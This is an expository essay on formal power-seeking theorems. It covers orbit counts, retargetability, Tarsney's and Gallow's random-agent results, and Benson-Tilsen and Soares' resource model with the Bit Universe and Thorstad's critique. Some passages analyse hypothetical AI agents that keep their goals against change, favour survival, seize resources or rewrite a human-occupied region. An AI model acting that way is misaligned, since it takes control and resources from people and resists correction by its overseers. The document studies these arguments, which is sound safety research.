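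For an artificial agent with known inputs, it makes sense to start from those inputs, merge states whose differences don't matter to any of its possible goals, and add any hidden facts those goals could depend on. A ball in a valley has no inputs, so the modeller has only goals to work from and must say whose they are. If the person with the ball cares only about which valley it ends up in, the modeller can merge the cells between the valleys.

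Repeating the count under other reasonable choices also shows whether the result depends on them. In the lamp example, most goals favour carrying on whether one counts final colours or whole sequences, although the fraction differs. For the robot in the four rooms, the majority disappears if it matters where the robot switches off. Until someone settles whether it does, the theorem can't establish that most goals favour staying on.

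## When surroundings are irregular and no exact copy exists

Even after a modeller has settled on the states and can defend each distinction, the surroundings may be too irregular to contain an exact copy. The many symmetries of physical laws do not solve this on their own, because they establish only ties between options.

### Symmetric laws and equal options

Suppose a relabelling of the states leaves the laws of motion and the available actions unchanged. Then every action at a state s has a matching action at the relabelled s, and vice versa. If an action leads from s to a state t with some probability, the matching action leads to the relabelled t with the same probability.

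Replacing each action of a policy that starts at s with the matching action gives a policy that starts at the relabelled s. At every step, the new policy is as likely to be in the relabelled version of a state as the old policy was to be in the state itself, so its visit distribution is the old one with new labels. The same argument in reverse shows that the relabelled s has no other options. The two option sets therefore match exactly, and neither can contain a copy of the other plus something extra. If the relabelling swaps states in pairs, s and the relabelled s tie in every orbit.

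For example, a second device at cell 4 of the six-cell track could let the ball roll to cell 5 or push it back to cell 3. The track would then be its own mirror image. From cell 3 or cell 4, the ball could roll down the near side, cross the ridge and roll down the far side, or go back and forth over the ridge forever, so neither cell would have an advantage over the other.

Cell 3 still has an advantage over cell 1 because it offers a copy of cell 1's only option and two other options. Swapping cells 1 and 3 produces this copy, but the swap is not a symmetry of the track, since the ball can go from cell 3 to cell 4 but not from cell 1 to cell 4. A strict result needs surroundings that match only in part. On a ring of identical cells, where an agent can always stay or step either way, no cell is better than any other for most goals.

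Turner and colleagues describe a favourable case in which a robot can move freely between three similar rooms. Each position consists of a room number and a place within the room, so the robot's long-run options fall into three matching groups. No room has an advantage over another, but any two rooms together contain two separate copies of the third. If the robot can stop anywhere, wandering between rooms is never strictly best. Settling in one of any two rooms is therefore at least as good as settling in the third for at least 2/3 of every orbit.

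### Near copies

The same paper warns that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and it leaves "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

The device described earlier sends a ball permanently into well A on the left or into well B or C on the right. If the ball comes to rest whichever well it enters, going right is at least as good as going left for 2/3 of every orbit. If the floor vibrates under the two right-hand wells, a ball in either of them spends 99% of its time in the lowest cell and 0.1% in each of ten cells around it, while a ball in A stays still. The system then has 24 states, including the start. No relabelling of these states turns rest in A into either of the options on the right, so the copy condition fails.

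There are 276 goals that give a reward of 0 to two states and 1 to the other 22. The right is better for the 23 that put a zero at A. The left is better for the 121 that put one zero among the eleven cells of B and the other among the eleven cells of C. The remaining 132 are ties. A slight vibration has therefore reversed which side is better for more goals.

More goals favour the left than the right, but usually by a much smaller margin. The advantage is only 0.001 per step for 120 of the 121 goals that favour the left, compared with 1 for all 23 that favour the right.

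This is an instance of a general bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every option in the small group can be turned into one of the large group's options by swapping labels and moving at most a share ε of the time from some states to others. Moving this time changes an option's value by at most ε. Pairing each goal with its swapped version then introduces an error of at most ε in each direction, so any goal that favours the small group by more than 2ε still has a partner that favours the large group. In the example, ε is 0.01, and only one goal favours the left by more than 0.02.

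So an irregularity can overturn the count, but it does so through goals for which the choice hardly matters. A modeller with a near copy can still make a claim about goals with a clear preference. If the floor vibrated the same way under all three wells, and A also had ten cells around it, there would be exact copies again.

### Power when goals are unknown

Tarsney works with lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. His "random agent" maximizes expected utility and picks at random between equally good options. Its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

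- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it.
- Every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability.
- The agent almost surely does not value all outcomes equally.

A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent with a choice of two is always at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to pick it, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. Each property has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests four ways of ranking situations by power:

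| Relation | What the more powerful situation offers | Tarsney's result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | all the other's lotteries, and more | strictly convergent |
| Interiority | all the other's lotteries, with room to shift the chances in every direction | absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | only weakly convergent |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy, with room to shift the chances in every direction | strictly convergent |

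The first two relations involve no relabelling, so they can hold in surroundings with no regularity. If an agent gets a new tool and nothing else changes, it can still do everything it could do before. Tarsney applies this reasoning to survival. A destroyed agent has a single lottery left, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. He also applies it to information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. He admits that both cases are idealized. Most real choices rule out some options, so inclusion rarely holds exactly.

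#### Two corrections for copies

Permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent because the extra lotteries may not change any agent's choice. In Tarsney's example, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down gives a choice of two lotteries. One is a copy with the first two chances swapped (1/3, 1/2 and 1/6), and the other gives chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. The extra lottery makes the second agent better off, but that agent would go down without it.

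If the three outcomes are resting states, this is also a counterexample to the strict part of theorem 6.13 as Turner and colleagues state it. The extra option is strictly best for some goals, yet the two sides tie in every orbit. The strict part fails here because the two sides share states, so the failure does not affect comparisons between separate wells or rooms.

Tarsney's results for the two permuted relations need a separate restriction, because he allows any relabelling, including one that moves three labels round in a circle. For example, one lottery might give three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and another might give them chances of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Each is a relabelled version of the other, so by his result a random agent should be equally likely to choose either. But an agent that cares only about the first outcome prefers the first lottery, while one that cares only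 about the second, or only about the third, prefers the second lottery. If nearly all the probability is spread evenly over goals close to these three, a random agent chooses the second lottery about two thirds of the time. The proofs work when the relabelling only swaps pairs of labels, as in the copy condition.

#### Options that power cannot rank

To prove that not even a weakly convergent ranking can cover every pair of situations, Tarsney compares two situations. They can be pictured as two devices that affect where a ball lands when it falls through rows of pegs into one of four wells. One device is a plate that can cover any one well, leaving a 1/3 chance for each of the others. The other is a magnet that can raise the chance of any one well to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Neither device's options include a copy of the other's.

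If one well is worth 0 and the other three are worth 1, the agent should take the plate, which guarantees 1, while the magnet gives 5/6. If one well is worth 1 and the others 0, the magnet gives 1/2 and the plate 1/3. In general, the plate is better if the two middle values add up to more than the highest and lowest together.

Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". An easy-to-please agent mostly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes, and a hard-to-please agent wants to reach a few good ones. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which device gives more power in a sense that predicts choices. The agents whose goals reversed the majority for the vibrating wells were also easy to please, as were those whose goals made one resting state beat two cycles.

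Suppose a third device can put the ball in any chosen well with a 99% chance, and the other wells share the remaining 1%. A hard-to-please agent gets an expected utility of 0.99, almost twice what the magnet offers. An easy-to-please agent gets about 0.997, only slightly less than with the plate. Tarsney uses "absolute power" to mean the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than with absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good because expected utility changes continuously with the probabilities.

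He therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about future AI agents if they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, an agent may not seek it if its prospects are already very good or if trying would require it to give up too much. If AI agents exist among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and rules out things they may want, he thinks the thesis may predict little.

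### Desires drawn at random

The impossibility result relies on lopsided goals, such as one bad outcome among many good ones. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) excludes this tilt by assuming that the agent's desires for different possible worlds are independent, have the same average value, and are as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it. The plate and the magnet are then equally likely to be better, because flipping every value around the average turns each goal that favours the plate into an equally likely goal that favours the magnet.

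Gallow proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever their consequences. This requires no symmetry in the surroundings, because all the symmetry is in the assumed distribution of desires.

With three or more acts, the agent can be more likely to choose one than another. If desires are normally distributed with the same spread, and no two acts can lead to the same world, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. An uncertain act averages over several worlds, so its value tends to be moderate, while an act with a certain outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad. If two acts have certain outcomes and a third is a coin toss between two further worlds, the coin toss is best about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. Gallow also shows that, even without normal distributions, each of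 n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 1/4 for three acts.

None of this contradicts the results on copies, which compare groups of plans. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes, each plan in any pair of complete plans is equally likely to be the better one, but four of the five plans begin with waiting. If the agent's desires for the prizes are independent draws from one distribution, waiting on the first day is best with probability 4/5.

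Gallow finds a similar tendency for an agent to keep its present desires. Suppose that it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. It may also care about the change itself, so choosing a after changing its desires is a different result from choosing a without changing them. Two of the three possible results therefore follow from keeping its desires. If the value it places on each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps them with probability 2/3.

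A tendency to favour plans with more later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by playing, so an agent with randomly drawn desires is, other things equal, more likely to play. Gallow concludes that random desires produce no general tendency to seek resources, technology or survival, and that the tendencies they do produce at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

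The result here depends heavily on the independence assumption. Someone who wants a particular painting to survive will value a huge number of otherwise different worlds in which it does, and steps that protect the painting help in all of them. A calculation that treats each world's value as a separate draw leaves out this shared benefit.

### Retargetability

Tarsney and Gallow each keep the surroundings general and put the symmetry into the agent's unknown goals. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), start instead from how a system responds when someone changes its settings. They consider two sets of outcomes, A and B, and a system with a setting θ, which could be a dial position, a utility function or the reward in a training process. For each value of θ, the system has some probability of producing an outcome in A and some probability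 of producing one in B.

The system is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. It is retargetable n times over if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each of them turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new settings are all among those allowed.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting settings.

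In every orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour B as favour A. The proof of this theorem uses the same count that gave n/(n + 1) for n separate copies, applied to settings instead of goals.

#### A thermostat and a ball

A thermostat has three settings: 18, 20 and 22 degrees. Let A be the outcome that the room settles at 18, and let B contain the outcomes that it settles at 20 or at 22. Only the 18 setting leads to A. Swapping 18 with either 20 or 22 turns that setting into one that leads to B. The thermostat is therefore retargetable from A to B in two ways, and two of its three settings lead to B.

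This check doesn't require visit distributions, so irregularities that would rule out an exact copy don't affect it. The room may take ten minutes to reach 18 degrees and two hours to reach 22, with draughts at odd intervals, as long as it ends up near the temperature set on the dial.

The heater does matter, because the room must be able to reach B under the new setting:

| Heater | Dial at 18 | Dial at 20 | Dial at 22 | Settings that lead to B |
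|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 18 | 20 | 22 | 2 of 3 |
| can hold at most 20 degrees | 18 | 20 | 20 | 2 of 3 |
| can hold at most 18 degrees | 18 | 18 | 18 | none |

With the weakest heater, turning the dial changes nothing, so the thermostat is no longer retargetable. The second condition also fails if a landlord blocks the 22-degree setting. Only the swap of 18 and 20 then remains, and the guarantee falls from 2:1 to 1:1.

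A ball in a valley with a single lowest point settles there wherever it starts. If A is that point and B is any set of other places, no permutation of starting positions can redirect the ball from A to B. Turner and Tadepalli describe an abstract counterpart, a rule that picks A whatever its setting.

Retargetability is also one of Flint's three measures in *The ground of optimization*, but there it means that a microscopic change gives the system a new target and leaves it an optimizing system. Turner and Tadepalli don't limit the size of the change or require the system to withstand disturbances. If someone with a digger can put the valley's lowest point in any of three places, the valley's shape is a setting, and the ball is retargetable in their sense. The count is then of the shapes the person could dig. A thermostat with two settings in A and one in B may well be retargetable in Flint's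 sense, but it is not retargetable from A to B in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because a permutation cannot map both A settings to the single B setting.

The choice of setting can also reverse the result. In the vibrating wells example, suppose a dial with marks A, B and C determines where the device drops the ball. Two of the three marks lead to the right, regardless of the vibration. If the setting is instead a reward for each of the 24 states, and the device maximizes average reward, many more of the goals with two zeros favour the left than the right.

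#### Choices that are not optimal

The theorem concerns how choices change with the setting, so it doesn't require the choices to be good. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, where going left means death by a ghost and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a player that maximizes utility goes right in four of the six possible orders, and so does a player that minimizes it.

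A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. If it accepts anything worth at least 3, two of the three outcomes always qualify. In the two arrangements where the ghost is worth 0, the satisficer is sure to go right. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit qualify, so it is equally likely to go either way. The right is favoured in two arrangements and the left in none, which satisfies the theorem, though the other four are ties.

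For rules that depend only on expected utility, the general proof again assumes that B contains n separate copies of A, and that the swaps leave the full set of available outcomes unchanged. It is not enough for B to have more outcomes than A. Suppose that A offers outcome 1 for certain, while B offers a lottery with a 70% chance of outcome 2 and a 30% chance of outcome 3, and another with those chances reversed. If one outcome is worth 0 and the other two are worth 1, A is better in two of the three arrangements, because B's best lottery is worth only 0.7 when outcome 2 or 3 is the bad one.

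Another approach is to consider only goals that depend on a few features, and to permute the feature weights instead of the rewards of all the states. In a small grid where going left leads only to triangles and going right leads to a circle or a star, this raises the guaranteed share of goals that favour going right from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts on a platform in the first room and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

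If a program chooses its first action by comparing the rewards of the five actions, permuting the rewards can retarget it from "down" to each of the other four. For at least 4/5 of the permutations of any reward, one of those four is at least as good as going down. The same bound holds for a program that learns the rewards by trial and error, if it has enough trials.

Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. Most rewards for the first action still favour something other than going down, but most rewards for later outcomes favour going down, because a dead player can't reach those outcomes. It therefore matters whether changing the setting redirects the system's immediate actions or the results it brings about. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability of immediate actions as less worrying and less useful.

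Their next case is a program that picks the best screen it could be seeing after 1,000 steps. Far more of these screens require the player to leave the first room than can be seen by staying in it. If at least n times as many require leaving, then for any reward, at least n times as many of its permutations favour leaving as favour staying.

Real programs have to learn how to reach those screens. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any weights, so permuting the weights cannot redirect it to the other rooms.

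An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key, instead of a key or nothing. If both items have positive weights, having both is better than having either alone, so an algorithm that finds the best result leaves the first room whichever item has the higher weight. Turner and Tadepalli argue instead that if such an algorithm stays, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be even more retargetable.

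Turner and Tadepalli base these arguments on what the algorithms are known to be able to do, and did not train agents on permuted rewards to test the arguments. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to learn many different tasks.

### Rewards and trained behaviour

In a 2023 note, Turner called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* practically irrelevant to alignment, mainly because of its "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions". A reward used in training need not become the agent's goal. A robot rewarded in the left room might learn to go through the blue door because that door led to the left room during training. If someone then moves the blue door to the right, the robot may go right, even though the reward function still favours the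 left room.

According to the same note, the later work on retargetability moves away from optimal policies and treats rewards more realistically. In that work, the reward is an input to a training process, and the output is a probability for each kind of behaviour. The theorem doesn't assume that the trained agent wants the reward.

However, someone has to show that training responds to permuted rewards in the required way. One can test a thermostat by turning the dial and waiting, but testing the robot would require retraining it with the reward in the right room and seeing whether it goes there. For advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli offer only the analogy that changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably reinforce different activities and so change that person's priorities.

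## Checking the resource conditions

The theorems on copies and retargetability compare many goals or many settings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead consider one agent with one goal, and ask when it will take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. The answer depends on how the parts of the world affect one another and on what the agent can gain from each, not on any resemblance between them.

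### Regions and a shared stock

In their model, the world consists of finitely many regions, each with finitely many possible states. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state fully determine the region's next state.

The agent also has a stock of resources. At each step it can allocate items from the stock to regions or keep them for later, but it can't allocate the same item to two regions at once. The items it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. One action, halting, requires no items, so it is always available. After each action the agent receives a set of items, which may include some, all or none of those it allocated, as well as new ones. These items and the ones it kept make up the next stock.

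Resources don't have to be matter or energy. A technique for smelting, for example, can be an item that lets the agent turn ore into metal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by giving the agent only ineffective actions in a distant region until it has used up certain items.

A strategy specifies all the actions and allocations from the first step to the last. It is feasible if the agent has every item by the time the strategy calls for it. Only the final state of the world counts towards its value:

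U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on that state. The agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest total value.

The theorems use five terms. Suppose the agent allocates a set R of items to a region, acts there, and gets back a set N.

- An action is null if it gives back nothing new (N ⊆ R).
- The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region.
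- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action gives back at least what the agent put in (N ⊇ R) and at least one action is not null.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no items from the stock.
- A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if, at each step, it uses only items that the strategy doesn't allocate to other regions.

A null action can be harmful, because the theorems concern whether the agent gets something out of a region, not how much harm it does there. For example, flattening a forest is a null action if the agent leaves the timber there. Picking fruit is not a null action, even if it doesn't hurt the trees.

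### Theorems 1 to 3

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which an agent loses nothing by using a region. If the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

If the original strategy already includes such an action, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we can replace its actions in region i with the cheap lunch. The lunch gives back everything it borrows at each step, so the agent's stock is never smaller than it would have been, and the agent can carry out the rest of the strategy unchanged. The other regions end in the same states, and the agent doesn't care how region i ends, so the total utility is the same. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if the lunch is free, we don't need to know which strategies are optimal.

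Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent has to use the region. Let u be the best total it can reach in the other regions without taking anything from region i. The theorem requires a cheap lunch in region i and a plan for the other regions that together meet three conditions:

1. The cheap lunch is compatible with the plan.
2. The surplus from the lunch supplies the extra items the plan requires, in time for each step.
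3. The plan's value, v, is greater than u.

Then, if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. Let c be the constant value of region i. The lunch and the plan together are worth v + c. A strategy with only null actions in region i gets nothing new from that region, so it is worth at most u + c. Since v > u, no such strategy is optimal.

The third condition, which is the easiest to forget, is that the agent has a use for the extra resources that the first two conditions let it get. If the agent can already reach the best possible result without region i, no plan is worth more than u. The theorem then implies nothing about what the agent will do in region i, however many resources the region contains.

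Theorem 3 assumes limited concern for region i instead of indifference. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of Uᵢ. If the other conditions hold and v > u + Δ, every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in region i. Even if the lunch leaves the region in its worst state, the total is v + min Uᵢ. This is more than u + Δ + min Uᵢ = u + max Uᵢ, which is an upper bound on the value of any strategy with only null actions in region i.

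Both theorems guarantee a single non-null action. The paper's introduction goes further and argues that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but how much an agent takes depends on how much it can use.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy in a region to flip a bit there between 0 and 1. The agent wants 1s, and each region's weight determines how much a 1 there is worth.

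Suppose two regions have four bits each. Region a reads 000X, and each 1 there is worth 1. Region h has four ordered bits, meaning each is a 0 or a 1, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy.

Without h, the agent must burn one of the three usable bits in a for each unit of energy. It can burn one and use the energy to turn another into a 1, which leaves one 0. If it burned that as well, it would have no 0 left to turn into a 1, so u = 1.

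With h, the agent can burn one bit of h at each of the first three steps, and turn a bit of a into a 1 at the second, third and fourth. Region a is then 111X, so v = 3. Burning bits of h is a free lunch, the energy arrives in time, and 3 is more than 1, so by theorem 2 every optimal strategy burns at least one bit of h. In this example, every optimal strategy burns at least three, because only 111X gives v = 3. The fourth bit of h makes no difference to the agent, so some optimal strategies burn it and others leave it.

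Giving the agent some energy to begin with shows the effect of the third condition:

| Starting energy | Most 1s in a without h | Most 1s in a with h | Does every optimal strategy burn part of h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | no |

In the last row, h is as easy to burn as before, and by theorem 1 at least one optimal strategy still burns some of it, although the agent does not need to burn any.

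Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that the agent burns all of h, or all but one bit, if the other regions together have at least as many 0s as h has bits and the agent cares about all of them. Their argument assumes that the agent starts with no energy of its own. If h had a hundred bits and the agent could use only three units of energy, 97 bits of h could survive.

Now suppose the agent does care about h, which reads 1111, and each 1 there is worth w. The best and worst states of h differ by 4w. By theorem 3, the agent will still burn part of h if 4w is less than 3 − 1 = 2, that is, if w is below 0.5. The next table gives the best total for each number of bits burned.

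| Bits of h burned | w = 0.4 | w = 0.7 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 3.8 | **5.8** |
| 1 | 3.2 | **4.1** | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | **3.4** | 3.7 | 4.2 |

At w = 0.7 the theorem no longer applies, because 4w is 2.8, but burning one bit is still the agent's best option. The theorem allows for the loss of everything the agent values in h, while burning one bit loses only 0.7. At w = 1.2 the agent leaves h alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the agent never leaves h alone, whatever its values, but they overlook the case in which h is already exactly as the agent wants it.

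A region can be expendable because of its current state, even when another region has a lower weight. In one of their examples, three regions have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and one relevant bit each. Suppose the first bit is 1 and the other two are 0. The agent can burn the first bit to set the third, for a total of 3, or burn the second to set the third, for a total of 4. It burns the second, because that bit is 0 and adds nothing to the total.

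### The checklist

To apply the theorems to a particular environment, one can turn the assumptions into questions:

| Assumption | Question | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regions | Does each region change only through its own state and what the agent does there? | Mining one valley poisons the river that waters the next. |
| Additive value | Can the agent value each region without looking at the others? | A collector wants two halves of a vase, but only as a pair. |
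| Resources usable across regions | Can the agent spend elsewhere what it gets here? | A hot spring heats only the ground around it. |
| Resources that never reduce what the agent can do | Can the agent leave them unused at no cost? | A hoard of gold attracts thieves. |
| A plan that pays for itself | Does each step give back at least what it took? | A mine burns more coal than it produces. |
| A better result | Does the surplus allow something the agent values more than anything it could reach without it? | The agent has already achieved its goal. |
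| An agent outside its environment | Can the agent go on acting and planning whatever happens in the regions? | A robot strips the region that contains its charging station. |

A small change to the Bit Universe shows why independence matters. Suppose that burning a bit of h also ruins an ordered bit of a. Every unit of energy then uses up one bit of a, whichever region it comes from. The agent can't get more than one 1 in a, with or without h, so the third condition of theorem 2 fails.

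Merging regions that affect each other restores independence. However, the agent is less likely to be indifferent to a merged region, and if everything merges, there is no other region in which to use the surplus. Merging also restores additivity for the collector, since the two towns that hold the halves of the vase become one region. But the collector has a strong interest in that region, which makes theorem 3 harder to apply.

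Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources never harm an agent because they can only give it more freedom of action. This holds in their model because the agent can always leave an item unallocated and no region responds to the size of its stock. Real owners have to store and guard what they have, and their neighbours may react to it. Tarsney also treats all-purpose resources such as money and computing power as helping with any goal, but concedes that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

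Every action has to return the resources it used by the next time step, a condition so strict that even the solar panels Benson-Tilsen and Soares give as an example may not meet it. If a panel takes one step to build and ten to generate the energy used to build it, the plan is not a cheap lunch. The theorem's conclusion can still hold if the agent doesn't need that energy for anything else during those ten steps, but a modeller would have to show that the whole strategy is feasible instead of relying on the theorem. Lengthening the time step to cover both building the panel and recovering the energy would also make the plan fit, but the model would no longer show anything the agent might have needed in between.

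Waiting carries no penalty in the model because only the final state has value. In the first version of the example, an agent that had to stop after two steps could burn one bit and set one bit without touching h, so a tight enough deadline removes the reason to use the region.

The last assumption is that the agent isn't located in any region, can't be damaged by anything in the model, and needs no resources to think. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this unsatisfactory, partly because it makes self-preservation awkward to express. They suggest representing the agent's death by leaving it with only ineffective actions once certain regions enter certain states. But the regions would then no longer be independent, unless the effect works through the stock, for instance through spare parts that the agent has to allocate wherever it acts. To represent computing power, they suggest an agent that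 can normally act only once every hundred steps, but more often if it acquires certain resources.

The agent also finds the best strategy without error. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a capable system that only approximates this agent would strip the same regions if it could work out how. They acknowledge, however, that the model can't be used to predict when a particular limited system would start.

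### One goal at a time

Unlike results based on the copy condition, these theorems don't depend on how many goals favor an option, so theorem 2 can establish that an agent with a known goal will use region h.

The two approaches also cover different goals. A world of two regions, a and h, with one bit each, has four states if we leave out X. Six goals give 1 to two of these states and 0 to the other two. Two of them are indifferent to h, such as the goal that gives 1 when a's bit is 1, and two are indifferent to a. Of the remaining two, one gives 1 when the bits match and the other gives 1 when they differ. The resource theorems don't cover these two because their value isn't a sum over regions.

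Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they don't count agents in their proofs. Supporting such a claim requires working out how many of the goals under consideration meet the third condition.

This is sometimes easy in the Bit Universe. Suppose an agent is indifferent to h and wants the first three bits of region a, which start as 000, to form a particular pattern. Of the eight possible patterns, 000 requires nothing. The other seven require energy, which the agent has to take from h because burning a bit of a would spoil the pattern. Theorem 2 therefore applies to seven of the eight goals. This count supports instrumental convergence in a way that a single application of the theorem does not, although it depends on which goals one counts.

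### Disputes over the model

Part of the dispute is whether a powerful agent would bother with any given region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region that humans occupy. They cite Frank Tipler's view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that this conclusion also requires that stripping the Earth would use more of the agent's resources than it yields, which they find hard to believe. They give figures of about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day, and ten times as much chemical energy stored in plants and other living matter.

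By their own theorem, however, the third condition fails for the Earth if resources are so abundant in other regions that the agent can get everything it could use there. It failed for the same reason for the agent that started with three units of energy. Their reply is strongest for goals that more energy can always advance.

They also discuss Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that intelligent systems would trade and cooperate. The model allows for this, because buying something in a region is also a non-null action. In the model, the agent will trade as long as trade gets it more than force would. The theorems don't determine whether trade or force is more profitable.

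Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the most detailed criticism. The shorter 2026 version leaves it out and concentrates on Turner and colleagues. Anyone checking the conditions should take them from the original, because Thorstad's restatement changes them. The restatement adds up value over all time steps instead of counting only the final state, and it lets the agent burn 1s but not 0s. In its version of theorem 2, the agent also follows the same plan in the other regions whether or not it eats the cheap lunch. Those regions then end in the same states either way, so an agent indifferent to the lunch's region can't gain by eating it, and the theorem's condition never holds. In the original, the agent changes its plan in the other regions to use the surplus.

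These differences don't affect Thorstad's main objections. He finds theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, since he himself grinds up coffee beans every morning and cares little for their welfare. An argument that AI systems in general are dangerous has to cover systems that care about people, and only theorem 3 is relevant to those. It implies that such a system will accept some trade-offs at people's expense if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad thinks the alarming case would be a trade-off large enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he sees no argument in the paper that an agent is likely to face one it regards as worthwhile.

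This is a fair description of what the theorems prove. The size of v − u depends on the world and the agent's goal, and the model doesn't specify either.

Thorstad also asks why the agent would give the human region a low weight. In the Bit Universe someone has to set the weights, and he thinks designers would naturally give that region a high one. The agent would then move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that caring about a region is different from caring about what its inhabitants want. Suppose the human region h is 0110, its inhabitants like it that way, and each 1 in h is worth 2 to the agent. If region a is 000X and the agent starts with no energy, it does best to burn two bits of a and turn h into 1111, so the high weight stops the agent from burning h but not from rewriting it.

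Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer assumes that the agent's values for the region differ from those of the people in it. Citing earlier work, they say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad points out that the theorems don't support this claim. It is a premise about how well designers can specify or teach what people want, and the rest of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's warning depends on it.

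#### Changing the agent

Thorstad proposes several ways to make an agent less willing to accept harmful trade-offs, and some of them can be tested in the model. One is to cap the agent's utility. Utility in the model is always capped, because there are finitely many states, and theorem 2 still holds. A cap helps only if the agent can reach it without the region in question. If region a were never worth more than 1, however many 1s it held, the agent would not need to burn h. Another proposal, risk aversion, makes no difference in this model because the outcome of every strategy is certain.

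He also suggests that the agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by it. Suppose the agent is indifferent to h and estimates a probability of 0.3 for burning three bits of h and 1 for leaving h alone. Burning three bits is then worth 0.9, and leaving h alone is worth 1. But burning one bit allows two 1s in a, so if its probability is 0.8, it is worth 1.6. The agent would still use h, but much less of it. That may be enough for Thorstad, who is concerned with catastrophe and not with every use of a region.

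*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement of the result, recommends a similar approach. Besides giving AI systems human values, it suggests designing capable agents that violate the model's assumptions. On this reading, a designer can also use the checklist to find an assumption that can be made false. The proof would then no longer apply, but its conclusion may still hold.

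## Applying the resource conditions to physical systems with basins

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, regions exist side by side, and the agent can take energy from one and spend it in another. Basins instead divide up the possible configurations of one system, which is in only one configuration at a time. When a ball rests in the left well of a track, the right well contains nothing that anyone could use. The two wells are therefore not two regions in the model's sense, and identifying a system's basins doesn't by itself identify any regions.

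### Splitting a system into regions

A system has regions only if it has separate parts, each with its own dynamics. Two copies of the six-cell track, each with a ball and no device, form a system in which each track counts as a region. A joint configuration is a pair of cells, so there are 36 joint configurations. Each ball ends up in cell 2 or cell 5 whatever the other does, so there are four joint attractors, each with a basin of nine configurations.

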